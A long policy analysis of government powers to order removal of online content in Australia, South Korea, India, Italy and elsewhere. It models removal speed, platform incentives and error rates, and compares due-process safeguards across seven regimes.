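In May 2024 Celine Baumgarten posted on X about a queer club for primary school students, and the person who ran the club complained. An eSafety investigator concluded that the post did not meet the legal test, so the Commissioner could not order its removal. The investigator still sent X a "complaint alert" saying that the post might break the company's own rules.

She sent it through the portal that X reserves for legal demands, and the form gave section 7 of the Online Safety Act as the legal basis. X hid the post in Australia 73 minutes later. It told Baumgarten it had done so to comply with Australian law. Instagram left the same post up.

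Baumgarten asked the tribunal to review the decision. eSafety replied that it had made only a request, so there was no decision to review. In February 2025 the tribunal ruled that the alert amounted to a removal notice, whatever the investigator had intended, and set it aside. X had already restored the post, saying it had withheld the post by mistake.

eSafety appealed and lost. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), three judges held that the tribunal was entitled to look at what the message conveyed to X. The principle behind the decision is that an official who acts without legal power shouldn't escape review for that reason, because those are the decisions that most need it. eSafety lists the case as finalised.

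Evidence in the case showed that eSafety relied heavily on these alerts. It sent a few hundred a year about the abuse of adults, but had issued only three or four formal notices in the 12 months before the tribunal's ruling. An eSafety witness agreed that the office preferred informal action when it achieved the desired result. Here, that result was the removal of a post that eSafety knew it could not order X to remove.

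The ruling doesn't make every informal request reviewable. One judge, Justice Horan, said the result might differ if a message made clear that it imposed no legal requirement. He was also inclined to think that the Commissioner could lawfully make such requests, a point the other two judges left open.

eSafety welcomed his remarks and said that its template now states more clearly that the platform doesn't have to act. This is fairer to platforms, but it could leave users worse off. If a platform still removes a post after receiving the clearer message, the user may have no decision to challenge. AUSPUBLAW's *The Government is not the same as us*, a commentary on the case, argues that many people obey an official whether or not the official has legal authority, so officials should answer for such instructions. That seems right for requests about particular posts.

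Baumgarten could bring her case only because X emailed her ten minutes after hiding the post and named the Commissioner.

### What changed after the ruling

The figures that eSafety released for abuse of adults show a sharp change in its methods.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints | 2,089 | 2,516 | 3,112 | 3,407 | 2,461 |
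| Complaints that met the legal test | 77 | 215 | 154 | 123 | 71 |
| Informal requests | 216 | 601 | 382 | 219 | 5 |
| Formal notifications to platforms | 1 | 0 | 1 | 44 | 57 |
| Removal notices | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

In every full year, informal requests outnumbered the complaints that met the legal test. Unless staff often sent several requests about one complaint, many requests must have concerned lawful posts, or at least posts that the Commissioner couldn't order a platform to remove.

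Requests almost stopped in the second half of 2025. eSafety made more use of formal notifications, which tell a platform about material that meets the legal test. It issued 64 notices through the two formal methods in those six months, close to the 71 complaints that qualified. The tribunal's decision therefore seems to have moved eSafety back towards the cases Parliament gave it power over. People whose complaints fall just short of the test probably get less help as a result.

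eSafety's *LOG 164 Document Set* (2026) shows who had complained. Government departments or their staff accounted for 40 of the 601 requests in 2022–23, and for 80 of about 1,400 over four years. Some of these people may have been public servants facing abuse at work. The figures don't show whether any were officials trying to remove criticism, which is a reason to publish more detail about them.

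When eSafety announced its appeal, it noted that an independent review of the Act had recommended that it keep its informal contact with platforms but clarify how that contact works.

### Scam websites

Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, is mainly responsible for dealing with fake investment offers. Since July 2023 it has passed suspected scam and phishing websites to a specialist contractor that works to get them taken offline. The service removed more than 7,300 sites in its first year and about 14,000 in its first two, or roughly 20 a day. These figures count scam sites whether or not the scammers used AI.

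The method suits fraud because a fake trading platform has no lawful audience. It also avoids a mistake ASIC made in 2013, when it asked internet providers to block a scam site's IP address. This blocked more than 1,000 unrelated websites that shared the address, including Melbourne Free University's. Taking down one site at its host is more precise, but an owner wrongly identified as a scammer still has to work out that the regulator was behind the removal. The totals don't show how often that happens.

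### South Korea's review commission

South Korea's review commission, long known as the Korea Communications Standards Commission, examines online content and sends platforms or internet providers "correction requests" to delete or block it. The platform or user has 15 days to object, but the same commission decides the objection. The president appoints the commission's nine members, choosing six from names that the National Assembly puts forward.

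A correction request is not formally an order. But in a 2010 case about a pastor's posts on cement made from industrial waste, a Seoul court ruled that people could challenge these requests as government decisions. The Australian judges reached much the same conclusion 16 years later. Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the commission's power in 2012.

In South Korea, if a platform ignores a request to remove unlawful content, a separate government regulator can issue an order, and defying the order can be a crime. Platforms therefore have good reason to comply with the initial request.

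The commission has a faster procedure for sexual deepfakes. Members vote electronically, without waiting for a meeting, and aim to decide within 24 hours. In 2024 the commission requested the removal or blocking of about 23,000 sexual deepfakes, roughly three times as many as in 2023. The increase reflects a surge in the abuse as well as in the commission's activity, and the figure doesn't show how quickly the images were taken down. Foreign websites are harder to deal with, because blocking a page in Korea leaves the original online.

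A quick vote carries little risk with images like these, but the commission has also acted quickly on political content. In February 2024, after a police request, a subcommittee met urgently over a video that spliced parts of a real speech by President Yoon Suk-yeol so that he seemed to confess to misgoverning the country. The maker had labelled the video as imaginary, but the subcommittee decided to have 23 copies blocked. The video was similar to the comedian's nap-tax clip, and the subcommittee agreed to remove it as easily as a single official would have.

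### The December 2025 plan

On 10 December 2025 the South Korean government announced measures against misleading AI advertisements, such as those in which an invented doctor recommends a product. MLex's *South Korea unveils tougher penalties, platform duties to fight deepfake ads* (2025) reported that AI-generated content would need a clear label. Platforms would have to provide labelling tools and make sure people used them.

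Under the plan, the review commission would also review suspect advertisements within 24 hours, and an emergency process would let officials block harmful ones before the review ended, according to Euronews' *South Korea says advertisers must label AI-generated ads* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Government to Block Fake AI Doctor Ads* reported that the food and drug ministry would be able to submit cases on food, medicines and cosmetics through an electronic fast track that had previously covered only narcotics.

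Blocking before review is easier to defend for a paid advertisement for a fake cure than for an ordinary post, for the same reasons as in Taiwan. A review within a day would correct mistakes much sooner than Taiwan's system, which gives advertisers no review. But that depends on the commission having enough members to hold a review, and on the government defining "harmful" narrowly.

Only parts of the plan are clearly in place. It included damages of up to five times the loss for knowingly spreading false information. Parliament passed a law with punitive damages that month, and the cabinet approved its promulgation on 30 December (International IDEA, *Republic of Korea*, 2025). The law was due to take effect in July 2026. The Fair Trade Commission has also amended its advertising guidelines, so a before-and-after testimonial from an AI-generated customer can now be unlawful if it exaggerates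 what a product does (Chambers, *KFTC amends regulations and guidelines on AI-related advertising*).

A separate AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies that provide AI services to label realistic output, but the duty doesn't cover advertisers who use someone else's tool. It is unclear whether the Assembly has since passed the labelling duty for advertisers or the emergency block.

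The damages law reaches beyond advertising. DW reported that websites must remove comments that the government regulator deems false or defamatory, and that the regulator can impose fines of up to 1 billion won (about US$690,000). Critics quoted by International IDEA said the law defined false information too vaguely and moved decisions from courts to platforms and regulators. Journalists' groups warned of self-censorship. A reporter may be unable to prove an allegation about a minister without exposing a source.

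### Who holds the power now

The October 2025 reorganisation changed both Korean bodies. The government regulator, which can issue orders, became the Korea Media Communications Commission and grew from five members to seven, three of them standing (MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025)). The review commission, which sends the requests, also got a new name, and its chair became a public official whom the Assembly can question before appointment and impeach afterwards.

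The Assembly passed the bill by 176 votes to 1, and the old regulator's chair, Lee Jin-sook, automatically lost her job. She said that only the agency's name had changed, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Passes Bill to Abolish Korea Communications Commission*. Lee had an obvious interest in saying so, but abolishing an agency is a convenient way to remove a chair before their term ends.

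South Korea's new regulator held its first full meeting on 10 April 2026, more than six months after it replaced the old one (State Media Monitor's *South Korea*). Any order that needed a vote of the full commission would have had to wait until then.

Critics had questioned the review commission's independence long before the change. In 2023 a whistleblower reported that Ryu Hee-rim, then its chair, had enlisted family members to file complaints with it. Ryu denied wrongdoing. Because the commission acts on complaints, a chair who could arrange them could also choose its targets.

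### One commissioner or a committee

A single commissioner can sign a notice without gathering votes, but is not clearly faster in practice. Cook waited three weeks for a notice because eSafety tried an informal request first, while Korea's committee members can decide on a sexual deepfake within a day. The committee's weakness is that it can stop working altogether. Cha, in *'Controversy over Delayed Launch' Korea Communications Standards Commission to "Improve Laws*, reported that the review commission had started late each time a new group of members was due to take over. A country that relies on a committee for urgent removals needs a rule that keeps the old members in place until the new ones arrive.

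A single office should also be more consistent than a committee, but Cook's case gives some reason for doubt. He reported several posts on X, and at least one besides Elston's seems to have called him a woman, but eSafety pursued only Elston's. The difference may have been justified, since Elston's post also mentioned psychiatric wards. The tribunal's detailed reading of the legal test should make later decisions more consistent, but it would do the same for a committee.

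Both designs are exposed to political pressure. Australia's communications minister appoints the Commissioner, and the office's decisions become associated with one person. After the Baumgarten ruling, an opposition senator, Sarah Henderson, called for an investigation and said that the Commissioner had arguably misled X by making the alert look like a legal notice (Henderson, in *Albanese Government must investigate misuse of eSafety Commissioner's powers*). In theory, a committee spreads this pressure across its members and includes people chosen by the opposition, but in Korea parties fought over the seats, and vacancies can give one side control.

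Australia's stronger protection is the tribunal, which overruled the Commissioner in both X cases. A government unhappy with the Commissioner could appoint a more compliant one when the term ended, but platforms and users could still challenge the new Commissioner's notices in the same tribunal.

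## What speed gains and what it costs in wrongful removals

India cut its takedown deadline from 36 hours to three, but the benefit depends on how quickly people see the posts. If most of a post's audience has seen it by the afternoon, removing it that evening does little more good than removing it the next day.

### How quickly posts lose their audience

Suppose the rate at which a post gains views halves every h hours, so that it gets half of its views in the first h hours, a quarter in the next h hours and so on. Removing it after T hours then prevents a share 2^(−T/h) of its views. If h is 12, removal after three hours prevents 84% of the views, after 36 hours 12.5%, and after 48 hours about 6%. If h is 72, the figures are 97%, 71% and 63%. India's change from 36 hours to three would raise the share of views prevented by 72 percentage points in the first case and 26 in the second.

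Researchers have measured how quickly posts on some services get half of their views or engagement. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over 11 hours and checked them again after 24. The median tweet got half of its first day's views in about 80 minutes. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) studied Facebook posts from news providers. The median post took three hours to collect half of its likes, comments and shares, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025).

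*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) quotes rougher, self-published estimates for other services of 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. The same estimates put Twitter at 24 minutes and Facebook at 105 minutes, well below the measured figures, so the Instagram and YouTube numbers could also be some way off.

| Half-life | Views prevented by removal after 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
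|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes (X, formerly Twitter) | 21% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 3 hours (Facebook) | 50% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 20 hours (Instagram) | 90% | 44% | 19% |
| 8.8 days (YouTube) | 99% | 92% | 85% |

On these numbers, even India's three-hour deadline is late for a typical post on X, and the American 48-hour deadline prevents almost no views there. Speed matters much less on YouTube, where removal after two days still prevents most of the views. The bigger problem on YouTube may be finding the videos. *A First Look at Scams on YouTube* (Bouma-Sims and Reaves, 2021) found that scam videos had a median lifetime of nearly nine months.

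The formula underestimates the value of late removal, though. It predicts that a Facebook post with a three-hour half-life has practically no audience left after two days, but 16.5% of engagement in the Facebook study came after that point. About a third of the tweets added more than 10% to their view counts between the first day and the third. A few posts keep spreading long after the rest have stopped, and the top 1% of the English-language Facebook posts received 58% of all engagement. A late removal can still prevent a lot of engagement if it catches one of these posts.

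### The time before anyone complains

A legal deadline starts when the platform receives a notice, which may be days after the post went up. If the notice arrives D hours after posting and the platform removes the post T hours later, removal prevents a share 2^(−(D+T)/h) of the views, where h is the half-life of the post's views in hours. For a post with a 12-hour half-life that an official finds after two days, 6% of the views are still to come. Cutting the deadline from 36 hours to three would prevent less than 5 percentage points more of the views, compared with 72 if the notice had arrived as soon as the post went up.

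Delays between posting and removal are common. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the EU's database of statements of reasons to measure these delays in 2024, counting only content that platforms had themselves classified as illegal. The expected delay was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 286 on YouTube. On TikTok, non-consensual intimate images stayed up for about 6 days and fraud for 54.

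Most platforms reported a median response time of under 24 hours, so slow responses to notices can't explain most of the delay. Much of it must come before anyone flags the content. The sample may be unusual, though, because platforms treat very few removals as legal questions, and those could be the slowest.

The researchers then simulated how posts spread among 10,006 accounts, connected by real Twitter follower links, and removed illegal posts at different speeds. When removal took under nine hours on average, the amount of illegal content and people's exposure to it fell by 95% to 100%. When it took an average of one day, exposure fell by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal made no real difference. The simulation favors removal by assuming that deleting a post also deletes every reshared copy and that nobody uploads the file again.

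Actual removals achieve much less than that. Edelson and colleagues modelled how much engagement each removed Facebook post would otherwise have received, and estimated that removal had prevented only 24% to 30% of it. Most of the removed posts were some kind of spam. An earlier study, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023), examined the posts that Facebook removed nearly a week after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Those removals disrupted less than 1% of the predicted future engagement.

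A government that wants fewer people to see fraud might therefore do better to speed up detection and reporting than to shorten the deadline again. Taiwan's reporting mailbox for public figures is an inexpensive example. It addresses the longest part of the delay without reducing the time reviewers have to decide whether a report is right.

### Reposts and replacement advertisements

The formula treats each post separately, but posts lead to other posts. Schneider and Rizoiu model this the way epidemiologists model an infection. If each post triggers n further posts on average, and n is below 1, the whole chain averages 1/(1 − n) posts. For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, n was typically 0.75, which gives a chain of four. Removing every harmful post after 24 hours would lower n to about 0.65 and the chain to about 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, where n was 0.44, the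 reduction would be 13%.

Half of the direct responses to these tweets came within 7 to 14 minutes, so the simple formula would have predicted no benefit from removal a day later. In the model, late removal helps because some responses arrive very late and each one can start its own chain of responses. The benefit is greatest for the posts that spread most. But the model assumes that the platform also finds and removes each harmful response within 24 hours, which would be hard when nobody has reported most of them.

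Separate uploads are harder to deal with. If ten accounts post the same fake video and a notice lists one of them, removal can prevent only that account's share of the views. A duty to find identical copies helps only if the other nine are exact copies.

Paid advertisements need a different formula because the advertiser buys the views, which probably arrive at a steadier rate until the money runs out. If an advertisement would have run evenly for three days, removing it after three hours prevents 96% of the views, after 24 hours 67%, and after 48 hours 33%. A short deadline therefore seems more useful for advertisements than for ordinary posts on a fast-moving service.

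Many scam advertisements don't last three days. *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025), a study for Austria's regulator, identified 634,000 fraudulent or problematic advertisements on Facebook and Instagram over three months. About 71% were for online gambling and 13% for investment fraud, and the total does not separate synthetic from ordinary content. Each advertisement had roughly 1,600 views in the EU. Meta had already removed 62% of them by the time of data collection. But many had run for only a few days or even hours, and new ones kept appearing, some from pages that Meta had supposedly disabled.

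American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Broken Promises*, a report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, examined the biggest spenders on political advertising on Meta's platforms. It found 63 scam advertisers that had run more than 150,600 advertisements, according to The Star's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says* (2025). Some used deepfakes, including one in which Donald Trump promised stimulus cheques. Meta had removed advertisements from all 63 within the previous year, but nearly half were still advertising. Big spenders are probably more persistent than the average scammer, so the share still advertising would be lower in a wider sample.

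A scammer like this loses little money when an advertisement is removed. Suspending the account costs the scammer more, which is a reason to prefer Taiwan's law, where a notice also requires the platform to suspend the advertiser. Scammers can still open new accounts or impersonate other people, as they did in Singapore.

The website behind an advertisement can also outlast it. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) traced 5,854 web domains from scam text messages and found a median lifetime of 118 days. The domains in social media advertisements may differ, but if they last about as long, a scammer can use the same site for dozens of successive advertisements. Taking down the site, as Australia's financial regulator does, would then stop more fraud than removing any one advertisement a few hours sooner.

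### Why a platform removes doubtful posts

A platform's financial incentive to remove reported content can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that a reported item is illegal, F the penalty for leaving illegal content up, q the chance that the regulator imposes it, and v the platform's loss from removing something lawful. On average, leaving the item up costs the platform pqF and removing it costs (1 − p)v. The platform therefore saves money by removing any item with p above v/(v + qF).

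The American 48-hour rule sets F at a maximum of $53,088. Suppose q is 1% and v is $10, which is probably generous for one post by an ordinary user. The threshold is then 10/541, or 1.8%. A platform applying this threshold would delete a batch of 1,000 posts even if it expected 980 of them to be lawful.

The result is very sensitive to q, which nobody knows. If the chance of a penalty is one in 10,000, the threshold rises to 65%. With no known case under the rule, a platform could reasonably assume that q is low. Its lawyers may still be cautious, because the first case could cover thousands of items at once.

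The customer's value matters just as much. With q at 1%, an advertiser worth $1,000 to the platform also raises the threshold to 65%. Horwitz and Tham, reporting for Reuters on internal Meta documents from 2024, found that the company banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged higher rates to advertisers it considered likely scammers but who fell below that threshold. Under the formula, Meta acted as if losing an advertiser cost 19 times as much as the expected penalty for keeping a fraudulent one. According to Fortune (2025), it had also capped the revenue it would give up to fight suspicious advertisers at 0.15%, or about $135 million.

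Banning a customer is a more drastic step than removing one advertisement, so the 95% and the 1.8% aren't directly comparable. But the gap suggests that the same penalty could make platforms too quick to remove ordinary users' posts and still leave them too slow to act against advertisers. A government that wants to raise penalties should therefore start with paid advertising.

A low threshold is sometimes justified. Suppose a fake trading advertisement would cost its victims $5,000, and wrongly removing a genuine one would cost the advertiser $500. By the same reasoning, the best threshold for society is 500/5,500, or about 9%, so a platform should remove an advertisement with a one-in-ten chance of being fraudulent. Wrongly removing the comedian's nap-tax clip may well do more harm than leaving it up, which would put the right threshold above 50%. The platform's own calculation is flawed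 because it leaves out both the victims' losses and the comedian's.

Removing a lawful post by mistake deprives the poster of the same share of views, 2^(−T/h), that a correct removal would have prevented, unless the platform restores the post quickly. For posts with a 12-hour half-life, cutting the time to removal from 36 hours to three makes each correct removal nearly seven times as useful and each mistake nearly seven times as harmful. Faster removal is worthwhile only if decisions remain accurate, and a moderator with three hours has much less time to check.

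### How often removals are wrong

*Facts and Where to Find Them*, a 2020 review of research, points out that outsiders can study removals under the law more easily than removals under a platform's private rules, because the law is public and there is more information about what platforms take down. By then, experts had documented significant problems with removals under American copyright law and German hate speech law. Those studies predate the current deadlines and mostly concern ordinary content.

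More recently, the Future of Free Speech project tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in mid-2023, recorded which ones disappeared and assessed whether they had been legal. Truong and colleagues reproduce the results, which show that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal, depending on the country and the platform.

The data on deleted comments are weak evidence of wrongful removal, because some users deleted their own comments, the people who run pages deleted others, and platforms may lawfully ban insults and spam that no statute forbids. The data are more useful for showing how rare illegal comments are. At most 0.9% of all comments were illegal, and on Facebook in Germany about 0.002% were.

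Meta estimated that in the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was wrong. It added that mistaken removals came to less than 0.1% of everything people posted. With hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, that could still be hundreds of millions of mistakes.

Meta counted these errors itself, under its own rules, and most of the decisions had no legal deadline. None of the governments that issue takedown orders publishes a similar estimate. Police officers working through lists of links are unlikely to do much better than a company that makes these decisions all day, though officials may choose clearer cases.

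### Italy's 30-minute blocks

Italy has tried a much shorter deadline for blocking illegal streams of football matches. Its communications regulator, AGCOM, has run a system called Piracy Shield since early 2024. A rights holder enters a domain name or an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) and attaches evidence. Internet providers then have 30 minutes to block the domain or address. Neither the regulator nor the provider checks the claim first.

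In February 2024 a mistaken block on one address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many customers, made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024 a rights holder mistakenly listed a Google domain for blocking, and Google Drive and YouTube went down in the country for several hours.

The smaller mistakes were harder to find because AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocks. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues started from a leaked copy with nearly 11,000 addresses and 43,000 domain names, and checked it against websites where people can look up individual blocks. They searched for other sites that depended on the blocked resources, then visited those that responded and classified them by hand. In June 2025 the blocks were still affecting 510 sites unrelated to streaming, and had affected another 665 earlier. On average, these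 sites were affected for about 320 days.

The sites included hotels, restaurants, a car mechanic and a nunnery. A Portuguese hosting company noticed that it had lost email contact with its Italian customers. It asked its supplier for a new address without learning that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one. The researchers left out about 800 currently affected sites they couldn't classify, so the true number is probably higher.

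Blocks on IP addresses caused 508 of the 510 current cases, because hosting companies put many customers on one address or pass an address on to a new customer. Blocks on domain names caused the other two. Australia's financial regulator made the same mistake in 2013, and the problem lies more in blocking by IP address than in the deadline. A takedown order that names the exact web address of a post can't accidentally block an unrelated site, although the authority issuing it can still misjudge the post.

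Italy's 30-minute deadline also left no time to check what else was on the address, and the law did little to make up for this afterwards. At first it had no procedure for lifting a block. Since October 2024, owners who know their site is blocked have been able to ask the regulator to lift the block, and the regulator has up to five days, 240 times as long as providers have to impose one.

Piracy Shield seems to have some effect. A University of Padua study of internet traffic cautiously supports this, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests*. Pekic (2026), in *Italy*, reports a survey for the anti-piracy body FAPAV in which 37% of Italians said they had pirated films, television or sport in 2025. More than a million people had stopped in two years. The survey relies on people admitting to an offence, and greater fear of fines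 could explain part of the fall. Streamers also adapted. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names that Sommese and colleagues could follow, 61% later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the blocklist.

Most of the damage was avoidable without slowing the blocking down. A football match lasts about two hours, but the blocks had no end date. Sommese and colleagues recommend blocking only domain names, only for the length of the event, and telling the owners at once. They think France has had few complaints about wrongly blocked sites because it limits its blocks to a set period.

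Italy has not accepted the argument that the system lacks safeguards. On 17 July 2026 a Rome administrative court upheld AGCOM's €14 million fine against Cloudflare, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. Cloudflare said it would appeal, and complained that private parties could block lawful content without government oversight or a right of appeal.

### Measuring what people don't post

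Platforms can count the posts they remove, but the posts people decide not to write have to be estimated, usually by asking people or by comparing how much they posted before and after a law changed.

Surveys measure what people say about their own caution. Someone angry about a law has a reason to exaggerate, and someone very frightened may not answer. People also find it hard to say whether a particular law, a platform's rules or fear of abuse from strangers kept them quiet. A good survey would ask about specific posts that people drafted and abandoned, and put the same questions to people in a country without the law.

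Comparing post counts over time avoids relying on people's memories, but it can't easily distinguish posts that were removed from posts that people never wrote. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) compared the number of posts after Facebook tightened its vaccine policy with a projection from the earlier trend. Posts on anti-vaccine pages were 51% below the projection, and posts on pro-vaccine pages, which the policy was not meant to reduce, were 26% below it.

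Facebook may have removed many of those pro-vaccine posts by mistake, or the people running the pages may have posted less to avoid trouble. Either would produce the same fall in the total. Some of the discussion may also have moved to pro-vaccine groups, where posts were 25% above the projection, though the difference was not statistically significant. To measure a chilling effect properly, researchers would need the platform's records of deleted posts so they could add them back to the total.

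Nobody appears to have published a study of this quality on the takedown powers in India, Taiwan or Singapore. The 2026 jump in Meta's restrictions in India is not by itself evidence of a chilling effect, because the restrictions apply only to posts that people published. It could even mean that users were undeterred.

There are still good reasons to expect an effect, and an uneven one. Fraudsters lose little from a removal, but a comedian or reporter who has spent years building an audience under one name can lose a lot, especially where officials can have the whole account blocked, as happened to Shrishti Khanna in India. Satirists also can't rely on a label for protection, as the blocking of the spliced video of South Korea's president showed.

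Showing an AI-generated fake is often the best way for journalists to warn people about it. A newsroom that expects software to match the clip and trigger its removal may describe the fake in words instead, which is less useful to a reader who later sees the clip itself. A count of removals would miss this effect because the newsroom never posted the clip.

Wrongful removals could also affect people who use AI tools lawfully and never mention politics. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may post videos using a clone of their old voice, and a small shop may use an AI presenter because it can't afford an actor. If a platform treats signs of AI as a reason for suspicion, these users run a higher risk of wrongful removal than people who post ordinary video. Some will go back to ordinary video, and others will probably leave off the AI label to avoid attention, which would undermine the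 labelling rules that India and South Korea have adopted.

### Whether software can make the decision

Detection software works in seconds, so it can meet a three-hour deadline. But its results may not be accurate enough to act on when people have little time to check them.

Scam-detection software has improved quickly. Bouma-Sims and Reaves found in 2021 that a video's metadata, the information attached to it, was not predictive enough to separate scams from legitimate videos. In late 2025 Meta reported a test in which the latest large language models beat both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting celebrity impersonation. Meta didn't publish the error rates, and one test of one scam tactic doesn't show how the models handle parody. Newer models are probably better still, and over the next few years Meta plans to rely on them more and to use less human review where the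 work is easy to automate.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when illegal content is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of illegal items and also flags 1% of lawful ones. If 900 of 100,000 uploads are illegal, which matches the highest estimate for European comments, it catches 855 of them and flags 991 lawful uploads, so more than half of its alarms are wrong. If a platform uses the same detector to check 1,000 user reports, half of which are justified, it catches 475 illegal items and flags only five lawful ones.

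Software is much safer for checking reports than for scanning everything people post. A law that requires platforms to look for unlawful content on their own initiative, as India's rules partly do, pushes them towards scanning, the less reliable use. Scanning for exact copies of a file is an exception because it rarely picks the wrong file, though it repeats any mistake in the original notice.

Detecting that a post is AI-generated also doesn't settle whether it is unlawful. Even a perfect deepfake detector would flag both the comedian's clip and the fraudulent trading advertisement. The advertisement differs because it offers an investment that the minister never endorsed, which the minister's office can confirm in one phone call.

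That phone call takes time, and human reviewers have little of it. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates that moderators at the large platforms each handled 600 to 800 claims a day in 2020, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds per claim in an eight-hour shift. Software could help most by clearing the obvious cases, such as a known scam video with a new link, so that people can spend several minutes on the rest.

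Platforms can also limit the damage by removing obvious cases at once and reducing the visibility of doubtful ones until somebody has reviewed them, as Truong and colleagues suggest. Pausing an advertisement for a day does an honest business little harm. But a topical joke on X gets half its audience in the first 80 minutes, so a day of reduced visibility is almost as bad as removal, and the review would have to take minutes.

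## How mistakes are found and put right

A lawful post taken down by mistake goes back up only if someone notices the mistake and has both the power and a reason to correct it. The table compares one power from each of the seven regimes: Taiwan's fraud notices for paid advertisements, Singapore's police directions, India's notices under Section 79(3)(b), the American 48-hour rule, national authorities' orders under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Australian eSafety Commissioner's removal notices, and the South Korean review commission's correction requests.

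| | Taiwan | Singapore | India | United States | EU | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand removal | Police, ministries, city governments | Designated officers, in practice police | Senior officials and police | The person shown, or a representative | National authorities, under other laws | eSafety Commissioner | Review commission |
| Proof | None specified | Suspicion for scams, reasonable suspicion for most crimes | Written legal basis, no standard of proof | Signed good-faith statement | Explanation of why the content is illegal | Legal test for each type of harm | Members' vote |
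| Deadline for the platform | 24 hours | Set in each direction | 3 hours | 48 hours | None in the Act; 1 hour for terrorist content under a separate law | 24 hours | Unclear |
| Notice to the poster | Not required | Not required | Not in the rules, but one High Court requires it | Not required | Required, normally by the time of removal | Usually from the platform | Unclear |
| Reasons | Not required | Not required | To the platform only | Not required | To the platform and the poster | On request | Unclear |
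| Who hears an appeal | Nobody under the Act | An officer, then a judge or magistrate | A High Court | The platform, if it chooses | Depends on national law | The Commissioner's office, then a tribunal | The same commission, then the courts |
| Time to restoration | No procedure | About 7 days expected for simple reviews | No procedure | No duty to restore | Depends on national law | 15 months in one case | No published figure |
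| Published statistics | Removals | Directions and requests for review | Web addresses flagged | None yet | Orders received, by platform and country | Complaints and notices | Requests sent |
| Penalty for a false request | None specific | None specific | None specific | None | None for authorities | None specific | None specific |

The EU is the only one of the seven that guarantees the poster both notice and reasons, but it leaves appeals against orders to each country. Australia has the strongest appeal process, a tribunal that decides each case afresh, but people usually depend on the platform to tell them about a decision they could appeal. No government in the table publishes the share of its demands that turned out to be wrong.

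### A notice from the wrong officer

In October 2026 an Indian court added a safeguard missing from the country's rules by requiring that social media users get copies of content blocking orders. Mehta's *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* reports that Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya of the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police notice to Meta about the Facebook page of a news outlet, Haryana 24 News Network. He found that the officer who issued the notice lacked the required authority, and he ordered the page restored within 24 hours.

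The judge also held that the government must give users a copy of the notice it sends to the platform (LiveLaw, *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary*, 2026). The rules themselves contain no such duty (Hindustan Times, *In spotlight after HC ruling*, 2026). The court read it into them on the basis of natural justice, the principle that people should know the case against them and have a chance to answer it (Bar & Bench, *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*). An IT ministry advisory also asks platforms to share notices with the people affected, Hindustan Times reported on 2 December.

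Meta could have caught this mistake by checking who had signed the notice, without judging the page. The freelance journalist Sachin Gupta alleges a similar defect in the two police notices about his posts on X. According to Newslaundry, one post showed a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta learned of the notices from X. The news outlet Molitics also had to go to court, in Delhi, after its Facebook page became unavailable across India on 29 March 2026. Unnikrishnan (2026), in *Can State Take Down Your Post Without Hearing?*, uses that case to argue for digital due process.

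### Four American cases

American courts have dealt with the same problems in disputes over disability benefits, films, paperbacks and insurance. Their decisions aren't binding in India or Taiwan, but they are useful for judging the gaps in the table.

The Social Security Administration stopped paying Eldridge disability benefits after a state agency concluded that he was no longer disabled. He argued that the government owed him a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far extra procedure would reduce it; and the public interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

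Eldridge lost because the existing procedure let people see the evidence and reply in writing before payments stopped, the decision usually depended on medical reports, and anyone who won later received full back pay. These reasons apply poorly to removed posts. None of the seven powers in the table guarantees the poster a chance to reply before removal, and restoring a post later doesn't recover the audience it lost while it was down.

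The Court also treated reversal rates as relevant but not decisive. Officials had reversed between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions, depending on what the parties counted. The Court judged the risk of error across the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions. Facebook's European figures also depend on what is counted. It restored 35% of the items people complained about, but that was only about 3% of the number it removed.

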